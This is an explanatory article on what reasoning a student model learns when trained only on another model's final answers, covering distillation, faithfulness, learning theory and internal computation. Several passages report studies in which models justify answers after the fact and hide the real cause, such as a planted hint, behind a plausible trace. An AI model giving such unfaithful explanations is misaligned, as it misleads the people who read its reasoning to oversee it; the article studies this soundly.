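# What reasoning a model invents when trained only on another system's conclusions

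## How a student comes to be trained on answers whose reasoning is hidden

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Most companies that sell access to such models show customers the answer but hide the working. Other developers still use those answers to train their own models, which must then find the missing steps for themselves. A model trained this way may work out a procedure that solves the problem, pick up a rule that happens to fit the training questions, or give the answer first and then compose a plausible explanation. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because all three can give the same answers and two of them can give the same explanation.

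### Training on examples, and training on another model's outputs

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from a great deal of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Each example pairs a question x with a target text y. The training program computes a penalty, the loss,

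L = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole target, and then nudges the network's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime and the target is "not prime". A model that gives this target a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and at a probability of 0.99 the loss is 0.01. Only tokens in the target enter the sum.

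The text a model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops paths that fail. The model reads its earlier output as it writes, so it can use a result from one line on the next. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that such a pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose length grows with the problem. Writing down intermediate steps lets a model take as many as the problem needs.

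Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A year later, Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush used whole texts from the teacher as training targets, and in 2023 several groups began to include the teacher's reasoning steps. In the notation above, the target changes from y to a trace t followed by y, so the loss covers every step of the reasoning.

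Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The student solved 59.6% of the competition problems in the MATH500 benchmark when trained on R1's native traces (the ones it actually produced), but 44.0% when trained only on the responses that followed those traces.

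### What commercial systems reveal in 2026

Developers mostly cannot buy native reasoning traces. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens. A developer can request a summary and can see how many reasoning tokens the model used, because OpenAI charges for them. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Developers receive only the final output by default, can turn on a summary, and pay for the full hidden thoughts. Google elsewhere describes the summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

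Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. On its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, a separate model writes a summary of the reasoning, and the summary field is empty unless the developer requests it. Several of these models may refuse if asked to spell out their internal reasoning in the response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send customers an encrypted form of the reasoning, but only so that customers can return it on a later turn and the model can continue from it.

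According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) excluded OpenAI's reasoning models because they had never shown their traces. DeepSeek is the main exception today. Its *Thinking Mode* documents an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. Researchers in this area often use DeepSeek's models as teachers partly because this gives them a native trace to compare with.

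Companies hide reasoning traces partly to protect what they regard as intellectual property. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several competing labs of large-scale distillation from its models. Zhang and colleagues note that traces can also leak private information or the operator's instructions.

### Bare answers, final responses and summaries

"Training on answers" can mean at least three different things, which are often confused. A problem from Zhang and colleagues shows how much they differ. Given two vectors, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), the task is to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b.

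A bare answer is k = −1/3. It has no working at all, and a student that trains on it must supply every step.

A final response is everything the teacher shows after its hidden reasoning. Here the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, returned a complete solution. It computed the two vectors as (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), set their components in proportion, cross-multiplied and solved for k. A student trained on this text sees a derivation, but one with no false starts and no sign of how the teacher chose the method. Zhang and colleagues label this kind of data "Answer-only", and a reader who takes the label to mean bare answers will misinterpret their results.

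The last kind adds a reasoning summary to the final response. The summary for the vector problem describes a plan to compute one vector, then the other, then set up a proportion and solve it. It contains no numbers and garbles the first step. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GPT-5.4 mini's final responses, it scored 68.4% on MATH500. When they added the summaries, it scored 19.8%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, adding summaries raised the same student's score from 61.0% to 63.0%. Summaries therefore don't always hurt, but we can infer little about one kind of data from a result on another.

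In what follows, answer-only training covers bare answers and final responses, and the text specifies which wherever it matters.

### Three students and the number 91

In the simplest case, a teacher labels every two-digit number "prime" or "not prime" and shows nothing else, so the only thing a student learns about 91 is that it is not prime. Three students train on these labels until they make no mistakes.

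Student A divides by the primes in order. For 91, it finds that 2, 3 and 5 leave a remainder and that 7 goes in exactly 13 times. It writes this down and answers "not prime". Its trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Student B has learned that no two-digit number ending in an even digit or a 5 is prime, and that most other two-digit numbers are. It classifies the others as prime, except for fifteen it has memorised, which range from 21 to 99 and include 91. B is using a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the training questions without the computation that the task requires in general.

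Student C has memorised that 91 is not prime. Asked to explain, it recalls the answer and then writes "7 times 13", an explanation that can be identical to A's. The explanation is true, but C did not use it to reach the answer and would have given the same answer without it. This is post-hoc rationalization, reasoning text that justifies an answer already settled by other means.

All three students now get the number 8,633, which is 89 times 97. Its square root is just under 93, so a search for divisors has to try the 24 primes up to 89. Student A works through them, finds that the last one divides 8,633, and answers "not prime". Student B sees a final 3, doesn't find 8,633 among its exceptions, and wrongly answers "prime". Student C has nothing to recall, so it has to guess and then write something that fits the guess. If it guesses "not prime", it might offer "7 times 1,233", which is actually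 8,631. If it guesses "prime", it might write that no smaller prime divides the number, without having tried any.

The verdict alone may not separate C from A, because C's guess will sometimes be right. The factors will separate them, unless 8,633 and its factors were in C's earlier training data. An average score would not expose B very clearly either, because B's rule gives the right label for about 72% of all four-digit numbers, most of which end in an even digit or a 5.

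*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes A from C by how the question influences the answer. In faithful reasoning the influence passes through the trace, whereas in unfaithful reasoning a direct route from question to answer bypasses the trace, however plausible the trace looks. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) draws a similar line between traces that take part in the model's computation and traces that serve mainly as rationalisation. Real traces may well be mixtures of the two.

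Student C is hypothetical, but real models have behaved in similar ways. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) showed that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as the order of the options in its multiple-choice examples, can heavily influence a model's explanation, and that such explanations can misstate the true reason for an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and found models that switched to the hinted option and then justified it without mentioning the hint. They could predict this from the network's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on a milder case, "performative" traces, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

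### A faithful trace need not be correct, or useful

A trace is faithful if its steps produced the answer, so a good-looking trace that ends in the right answer can still be unfaithful. Suppose Student A mistakenly writes that 8,633 equals 3 times 2,878 (which is 8,634) and concludes "not prime". The answer is right and the step is false, but the trace is faithful because that step produced the answer. Student C's trace for 91 is correct but unfaithful. Nwadike and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness and validity (whether the steps are correct) as separate things to measure.

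It is hard to measure how often right answers come with bad steps in ordinary prose, because no program can check it line by line. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school problems in which a program knows which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on flawless traces for problems of up to fifteen operations. On problems of that size, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, an error a human reader could easily miss.

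A trace can also be useful without being correct. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces after shuffling a tenth of the tokens in the sentences before the answer. None of its traces passed the checker, but it solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean data. They note that these results don't measure faithfulness, since an invalid trace does not rule out sound computation inside the network.

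Accuracy is no substitute for that measurement. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful a trace was and whether its answer was correct, although less faithful answers tended to come with more uncertainty. Shen and colleagues point out that in distillation, too, a student's higher accuracy does not establish that anyone has recovered the teacher's original reasoning. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants a stronger student, but it matters a good deal to someone who reads the student's trace to find out why it did what it did.

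### Inside the network and on the page

A student can invent the missing reasoning in two places. One is inside the network, in the numbers that pass from layer to layer before it outputs a token. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces swapped between unrelated problems, so it learned to write about quantities that did not appear in the question. It still correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations. The text had nothing to do with the problem, so the calculation almost certainly took place inside the network, and the text at most provided extra room for computation. At fifteen operations, the model's accuracy fell to about 20%, not far above the roughly 15% it could have scored by always answering zero.

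Reasoning can also appear in the text the student writes. A student trained only on bare answers can still write a trace when prompted, because it learned what working looks like in its earlier training. It might use that trace to compute the answer, as Student A does in its long division of 8,633, or it might write the trace after the network has already reached an answer. Training on bare answers affects the hidden computation only through the final answer, and the loss has no term for the written trace.

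## What answers alone can and cannot reveal about the reasoning behind them

How much a student can learn from an answer alone about the steps that led to it is partly a mathematical question, and learning theorists have answered much of it since 2025.

### A rule applied T times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models the teacher as a single rule f that reads a string of tokens and outputs one more. The teacher applies f, appends the new token to the string, and repeats this for T steps. The last token is the answer, and the T − 1 tokens generated before it are the trace. The rule stays the same at every step, as a language model's weights do.

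Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and f outputs 1 if the last two tokens differ and 0 if they match. From the prompt 01 it produces 1, then 0, then 1, then 1. With T = 4, the trace is 1, 0, 1 and the answer is 1.

The student knows that f belongs to some family of rules but not which member it is. In one version of the problem, it sees all T new tokens for each training prompt, and in the other it sees only the last. In both, it is tested on predicting the last token for new prompts. A bare answer fits the second version, while a final response that shows its working falls somewhere between the two.

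The number of examples a student needs depends on how flexible the family of rules is. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the rules "output 1 if the number is at least c", one for each value of c, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either output on a single input, but no rule gives 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one, such as 1 for 3 and 0 for 8. To reach an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ, a student needs roughly (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension.

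### The price of hiding the trace

Joshi and colleagues proved that when a student sees only answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to T times the VC dimension of the family. They also found families for which the number does grow this fast.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives an example in which the answer reveals less than the trace. Each rule in a family contains a secret, infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This family has a VC dimension of 1, but the family of maps from prompts to answers after T steps has a VC dimension of T. From each matching prompt, a student that sees only the answer learns one bit, T places further along the sequence, while a student that sees the trace learns T consecutive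 bits.

Hanneke and colleagues then allowed 1s only at certain positions in the secret sequence. Depending on which positions they chose, the number of training examples needed grew as the square root of T, as the logarithm of T, or at essentially any other rate from constant to linear. They also proved that no single measure of complexity can both identify the families for which this number grows more slowly than T and bound its growth. So there is no general figure for how much harder learning becomes when the trace is hidden.

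When the student sees whole traces, the number of traces it needs does not depend on their length, T. Joshi and colleagues had an upper bound that grew with the logarithm of T, and Hanneke and colleagues removed that dependence for every family with a finite VC dimension. A trace of T tokens splits into T ordinary examples of f, each pairing a partial string with the next token. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Li (2026) proved that a student can learn to reproduce entire traces without a single wrong token at the standard rate for learning f one step at a time. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) achieved the best possible rate for binary tokens with a simple method, a majority vote among models trained on random resamples of the data.

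The number of answers a student needs grows linearly with T only in the worst case. If a family contains finitely many rules, the number depends on the logarithm of the family's size and not on T. For rules that fit into 1,000 bits, the bound in Joshi and colleagues is about 140,000 answers for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, for traces of any length.

This figure doesn't include the computation needed to find a rule that fits the answers, which may be the larger obstacle. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that take a weighted sum of the last d bits and output 1 if it reaches a threshold. Linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds suitable weights from the traces. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every such rule from the answers alone, even if it only has to do better than chance by a fixed margin. The proof assumes that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, which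 would follow from the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption, among other things.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) considers a student that predicts an answer, sees the correct one and moves on to the next prompt, which an adversary may choose. For families that a student can learn this way, the number of mistakes doesn't depend on the trace's length if the student sees traces. If it sees only answers, the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically with the length. Nearly every slower rate again occurs, and the computational gap remains.

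These results assume that the teacher always gives the same output for the same prompt, but language models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities. Doron-Arad and colleagues describe a family of just two random rules that is easy to learn one token at a time, but when the learner sees only answers, the number of avoidable mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the trace.

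### Parity

The input to a parity problem is a row of n bits. The answer is 1 if the bits at k secret positions add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five bits and secret positions 1, 2 and 4. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the bits at these positions are 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is 0. A trace can give the running result after each secret bit, which here is 0, then 1, then 0.

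Suppose the answer is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4, and a student has correctly guessed positions 1 and 2 but missed position 4. Its prediction is right only when bit 4 is 0, which is half the time. Every other wrong guess is also right half the time, however close it is, so training lacks the small improvements in prediction that gradients depend on.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, make this precise with an earlier bound by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The gradient differs from one possible secret to another, but the variance of that difference is at most

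G² / N,

where G limits how strongly the model's output responds to changes in its weights and N is the number of possible secrets. With 32 secret positions among 64 bits, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The gradient is then practically the same whichever secret is the true one, and a minute amount of noise hides what difference there is. Kim and Suzuki's impossibility proof assumes noise of this kind, chosen in the least helpful way.

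Running results make the problem much easier because each one depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Given the previous result, a student has to find that bit among 64 positions, and it can identify the right one because no other bit helps predict the next result. With 64 candidates at each of 32 steps, the student has 2,048 to check.

Kim and Suzuki trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on 100,000 examples of this size. Their traces combined the secret bits in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on. A model trained only on answers learned nothing in 350 passes through the data. A second model, trained on the intermediate results and given the correct earlier ones at each step, solved the problem. A third trained on the same results but had to build on its own earlier outputs, and it failed because its errors accumulated.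 Adding a check that held back later steps until the earlier ones were informative fixed this.

Rewarding each correct step can also work. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, and proves that a simplified transformer can learn every step of a parity trace in a single update.

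Answers alone are sometimes enough if training lasts long enough. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 examples in which six secret positions among 20 bits determined the answer. When the examples included running results, a model reached perfect accuracy in 5 passes through the data. Without them, most of the models they tried also reached perfect accuracy, but they were allowed up to 1,000 passes. The paper's theoretical result, that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of secret positions, applies only to training with limited memory and a fixed number of passes.

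The answers contain enough information to find the secret. Each one is an equation about the secret, and slightly more than 64 random examples will usually determine a secret among 64 positions. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds it quickly. Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can represent the solution. The training method causes the difficulty because it averages over examples instead of combining them as Gaussian elimination does.

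Having to find which input bits matter is only part of why parity is hard to learn from answers alone. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers the parity of all the input bits, which removes that search, and still derives a much better learning guarantee with intermediate steps than without them.

### Identical answers, different traces

A student that overcomes all these obstacles can predict the teacher's answers but may still have the teacher's reasoning wrong. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, distinguish two kinds of error. The answer error is the probability that the student's answer differs from the teacher's. The trace error is the probability that the answer or any part of the reasoning trace differs. The answer error cannot exceed the trace error, but it can be zero when the trace error is 100%.

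Their measure of what traces are worth shows how little this kind of theory addresses the second error. Suppose a wrong rule differs from the teacher in its answer on 1% of prompts, and in its trace or answer on 50%. In their measure, an example with a trace provides −log(0.5) ≈ 0.69 units of evidence against this rule, about 69 times the 0.01 provided by a bare answer. The full measure takes the least favourable case among all rules whose answers differ from the teacher's on more than a chosen share of prompts. It therefore excludes any rule with the right answers and the wrong trace, because such a rule predicts answers correctly.

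It is easy to construct different procedures that always give the same answers. In the five-bit parity problem, let procedure L add the secret bits from left to right and let procedure R add them from right to left. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, L writes 0, 1, 0 and R writes 1, 0, 0, so both answer 0. They agree on all 32 possible inputs because the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Wen and colleagues note that a parity trace is not unique for this reason. Kim and Suzuki's pairwise method also gives the same answers. Even all 32 answers are therefore not enough for a student to determine which procedure the teacher used.

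In terms of probability, let D be any collection of prompts and answers. L and R make D equally likely, so by Bayes' rule

P(L | D) / P(R | D) = P(L) / P(R).

If two reasoning processes predict the same answers equally well, seeing those answers doesn't change the odds between them, however many answers there are. Training methods that treat the missing reasoning trace as a latent variable, an unseen quantity to infer from the answer, have the same limitation, so they have to rely on the probabilities the student model already assigns to different traces.

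The gap between predicting a system's answers and identifying its reasoning can be arbitrarily large. In a construction by Hanneke and colleagues, two rules write different sequences on prompts such as 01, where one writes 0, 0, 0, 0 and the other writes 1, 0, 1, 0. Yet for every even number of steps, they give the same answer to every prompt. A student that knows it faces one of these two rules can then predict every answer before seeing any data, but it can't identify the rule from any number of answers, though it could from a single trace on the prompt 01.

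If two procedures always give the same answers, training on those answers cannot favour one over the other. This hardly matters when the only difference is whether the teacher adds from the left or from the right. It matters more when one procedure comes with a faithful trace and the other with a post-hoc rationalization.

### What could decide between them

A student still ends up with a particular procedure, so something other than the answers must determine which one. In the equation above, that factor is the ratio on the right.

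One possibility is that training tends to find rules with short descriptions and so avoids long lists of exceptions. Student B, which judged primes by their last digit, needed fifteen exceptions for the two-digit numbers. It would need 2,539 for the four-digit numbers, whereas the instructions for trial division would be no longer than before. A wider range of training questions can therefore make the real computation simpler than the shortcut, though the shortcut may be simpler on a narrow range. A preference for simplicity would not favor either L or R, because they are equally simple.

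Pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning, is a more likely source of the student's written steps. A model trained on many worked solutions will tend to write similar ones. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a small version of this situation. The model first trains on a mixture of parity problems, some with only the answer and others with running results from left to right. It then trains on rewards, which in one variant depend only on the last token. A trace that ran from right to left would receive the same reward, so if the model keeps to the left-to-right order, the habit comes from the earlier data. By the same argument, a student may write out the steps a textbook would use, even if the teacher used different ones.

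A network without the capacity to reach an answer in a single pass has to use its trace or fail. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analysed a single-layer transformer on a task that requires following a path through a graph, which it cannot do without intermediate steps. They proved that rewarding only the final answer leads it to a procedure that moves from one point of the graph to the next, and that this procedure extends to longer paths than those in training. The training data must include enough short paths, and learning becomes infeasible as their share approaches zero. This is good evidence that rewarding answers alone can produce genuine written reasoning when the network has no alternative. The result does not carry over to a large model on an easy question, because that model can answer without written reasoning.

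Questions from outside the training distribution can also distinguish two procedures if the procedures answer at least one of them differently. The number 8,633 exposed Student B this way. An investigator can look for such questions after training, and a developer can add them to the training data. If two procedures give the same answer to every possible question, as L and R do, only another kind of evidence can distinguish them. One example is the network's internal activity, which researchers have examined in models trained on multiplication and two-step recall. Another is how altering the trace affects the answer.

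## What computation forms inside a model trained to answer directly

A network that must answer directly does all its computation in its activations, the numbers it keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Training on answers alone rewards any activations that lead to the right output, whether they hold the intermediate results of a calculation or only clues that correlate with the answer.

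### Reading and swapping activations

If a model answers "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" by recalling first the performer and then the spouse, it should represent John Lennon somewhere in its activations before it outputs "Yoko Ono". Researchers use probing to look for intermediate values like this. They record the activations h at one point in the network for many questions and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum w·h, that predicts the value. If the formula also works on new questions, the activations contain that information. A variant called the logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the network's final output step to a middle layer's activations to show which word they already make most likely.

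A network can contain information that it never uses, so probing alone is weak evidence. Patching tests whether the answer depends on the information. The researcher runs the network on a question about another song, copies the activations that represent its singer, and inserts them into the run on "Imagine". If the answer changes to the other singer's spouse, the network was using the singer to find the spouse. If the answer stays "Yoko Ono", the network either found the answer another way or kept a copy of the information elsewhere.

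Testing a network on longer or unfamiliar problems is cruder but doesn't require looking inside it. The number 8,633 served as this kind of test for the three students. However, a network can fail such a test even if it calculates correctly on familiar problems.

### Multiplication from bare answers

Long multiplication has well-defined intermediate values, which makes it a good place to look for them. Write both numbers with the units digit first, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. Each digit of the product then comes from a running sum,

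ĉₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + the carry from the previous digit.

The last digit of each running sum ĉₖ goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, then 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Their last digits, from the units up, are 8, 0 and 4, so the answer is 408.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, giving it only the answers, without working. The training set held most of the possible problems up to sizes such as three digits by three. GPT-3 was nearly perfect on held-out problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. They continued training for about 60 passes through the data to see whether a general method would emerge late, as it sometimes does in small networks (an effect called grokking), but none did.

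They also predicted which patterns the model would pick up. Their measure was the share of uncertainty about an output digit Y that some input digits X remove,

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and its first digit depends heavily on their first digits. GPT-3 learned both patterns, so it often got the ends of an answer right when the whole was wrong. These patterns need almost none of the calculation. But the collapse on larger problems was not specific to bare answers, because GPT-3 also failed on them after training on written working.

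In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a much smaller network, a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The two-layer network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between, which depend on the most digit products and carries.

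The same two-layer network reached 100% when its training began with written steps and gradually removed them. So the network has enough capacity for the task, but training on bare answers doesn't find the solution, much as with parity. When Bai and colleagues changed input digits one at a time, the middle output digits of the successful network responded to every input digit that matters, while those of the answer-only network missed some. Probes also recovered the running sum far more accurately from the successful network.

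The pattern of attention, the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens, suggested how the successful network calculates. At various positions in the text, the first layer attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product. When the network outputs a digit, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the products it needs. This is a version of long multiplication, with the products stored across a text that contains only the problem and the answer.

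To test this account, Bai and colleagues again trained the network on bare answers, but added one extra target. At each output digit, a simple formula applied to the second layer's activations had to predict the running sum. The network reached 99% accuracy without reading or writing any intermediate steps. However, the extra target specified which intermediate value to compute, and bare answers don't provide that information.

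Answer-only training does not always fail at multiplication. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) includes, for comparison, results for MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on four-digit products and 90% on five-digit ones without steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the usual format, which separates digits that belong together by putting them all in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The network and the format, as well as the missing steps, therefore affect how hard it is to find the hidden calculation.

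### Showing the steps, then removing them

The method that succeeded in the two-layer network comes from Deng and colleagues. It is a form of implicit chain-of-thought training, in which a model sees written steps during training but has to answer without them afterwards. Training starts with the full working z₁, …, zₘ between the question x and the answer y. The program then deletes tokens from the start of the working, a few more with each pass through the data. Once it has deleted s tokens, the loss is

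L = −log p(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x).

For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Later it has to start partway through these steps, so it must do the missing part internally. By the end it writes only 408. Its training examples are then the same as those of a model trained without any steps, but it starts this stage from weights that already carry out the calculation.

Deng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, using 808,000 training problems of each size. They measured how often the model got the whole answer right.

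| Digits in each number | Steps never shown | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

The written working for a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens, which the trained model replaces with internal computation. An earlier paper, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), instead trained a student model to imitate a teacher's activations. The student reached 97% accuracy on four-digit problems but only 10% on five-digit ones.

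Gradual removal worked less well when Deng and colleagues deleted tokens twice as fast, or from the end of the working instead of the start. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not absorb all the steps, although it still exceeded 70% accuracy when it wrote some of them. The gains were also smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained without steps, 51% after gradual removal and 68% when it wrote the steps out. Gradual removal hardly helped Phi-3 3.8B, whose corresponding scores were 28%, 31% and 74%. Word problems don't all follow one procedure, which may make their steps harder to absorb.

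The method also works with reasoning steps from another model. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TwT*, trained students on full reasoning from several teachers, then on compressed reasoning, and finally on answers alone. Mistral-7B trained this way scored 47.9% on a set of maths problems while writing about seven tokens per answer, compared with 38.2% when trained only on a teacher's answers. TwT also selects its training examples by quality and diversity, so the stages may not account for the whole difference.

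A developer who has only a teacher's bare answers cannot use any of these methods directly, because they all start from written steps. Some written steps could come from final responses that include a worked solution, or from the student's own earlier training.

### Absorbing part of a trace

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model, Qwen3-4B, as teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem and the first part of a reasoning trace, anywhere from none of it to all of it, while the student receives only the problem. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns to respond as though it also had that part of the trace.

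On GSM8K, a student that had to absorb the whole trace scored about 92%, up from 86% before training, compared with 94% for the teacher. It wrote about an eighth as much as the teacher, but still nearly 300 tokens, because it writes out a worked solution. The result shows that a student can solve easy problems without the long exploratory trace, but it doesn't show that the student does all the arithmetic internally.

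Kalwar and colleagues also used graph colouring, in which the model assigns a colour to every point of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The solution contains no working. Students that absorbed 30% to 70% of the trace scored four or five points above the teacher's 92%. A student that had to absorb all of it scored 12%, down from 29% at the start. Kalwar and colleagues concluded that full absorption is not feasible on this task.

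The paper's comparison with ordinary fine-tuning complicates that conclusion. The same model, fine-tuned on finished colourings alone, solved 88.7% of new graphs like those in training, so it had learned more than a list of answers. It solved only 11.4% of harder graphs, which need six colours instead of three or four. A model fine-tuned on the same problems with full traces solved 95.4% of the familiar kind and 55.9% of the harder ones. The change in graphs therefore doesn't fully explain the answer-only model's drop, and that model seems to have learned a method that works mainly on the kind of graph it saw. It also may not have done all the computation internally, because each colour it writes is a partial result that it can read when it chooses the next.

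### Fewer layers than steps

A transformer usually has far fewer layers than a long calculation has steps, but it can sometimes still reach the correct answer because some calculations can run in parallel. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies automata, simple machines that move from one state to another with each input. One example is a marker that moves left or right along a row of cells on command and cannot move past either end. A person would probably find its position after 100 moves by following them one by one.

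A network can instead work out the combined effect of each pair of moves, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 moves. Liu and colleagues proved that this works for every finite-state automaton, and that the number of layers needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of moves. For the row of cells, two layers are enough if the network finds the last time the marker was at an end and counts from there. Liu and colleagues call all such solutions shortcuts because they use few layers, but they can be exact, unlike Student B's rules of thumb.

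Researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. In the network trained on the row of cells, some attention patterns picked out the most recent contact with an end, as the two-layer solution requires. This is real internal computation, but it does not follow the steps a person would write down. The training data gave the state after every input, so the networks had much more to learn from than final answers. When the researchers hid most of those states at random, the transformers sometimes found no good solution.

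The networks' accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, and it also fell when the mix of inputs changed. On parity, the networks appeared to count the 1s and then use a memorised table to look up whether the count was odd, so they failed on counts that were rare in training. Networks that wrote down each state as they went, with attention weighted towards recent tokens, remained accurate on longer sequences.

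A network can therefore succeed on familiar problems without having learned the general procedure, and it may still be computing something when it fails on unfamiliar ones. Training data with more varied lengths and counts would help fill in such a table, but only within the range the data covers.

### Recalling two facts in one pass

Two-step recall is harder to run in parallel, because a model can't look up Lennon's spouse before it has found Lennon. A model can also get the right answer without doing both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because that phrase often appears near Johansson's name. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions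 whose subject and answer may have appeared together in training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by using invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered directly.

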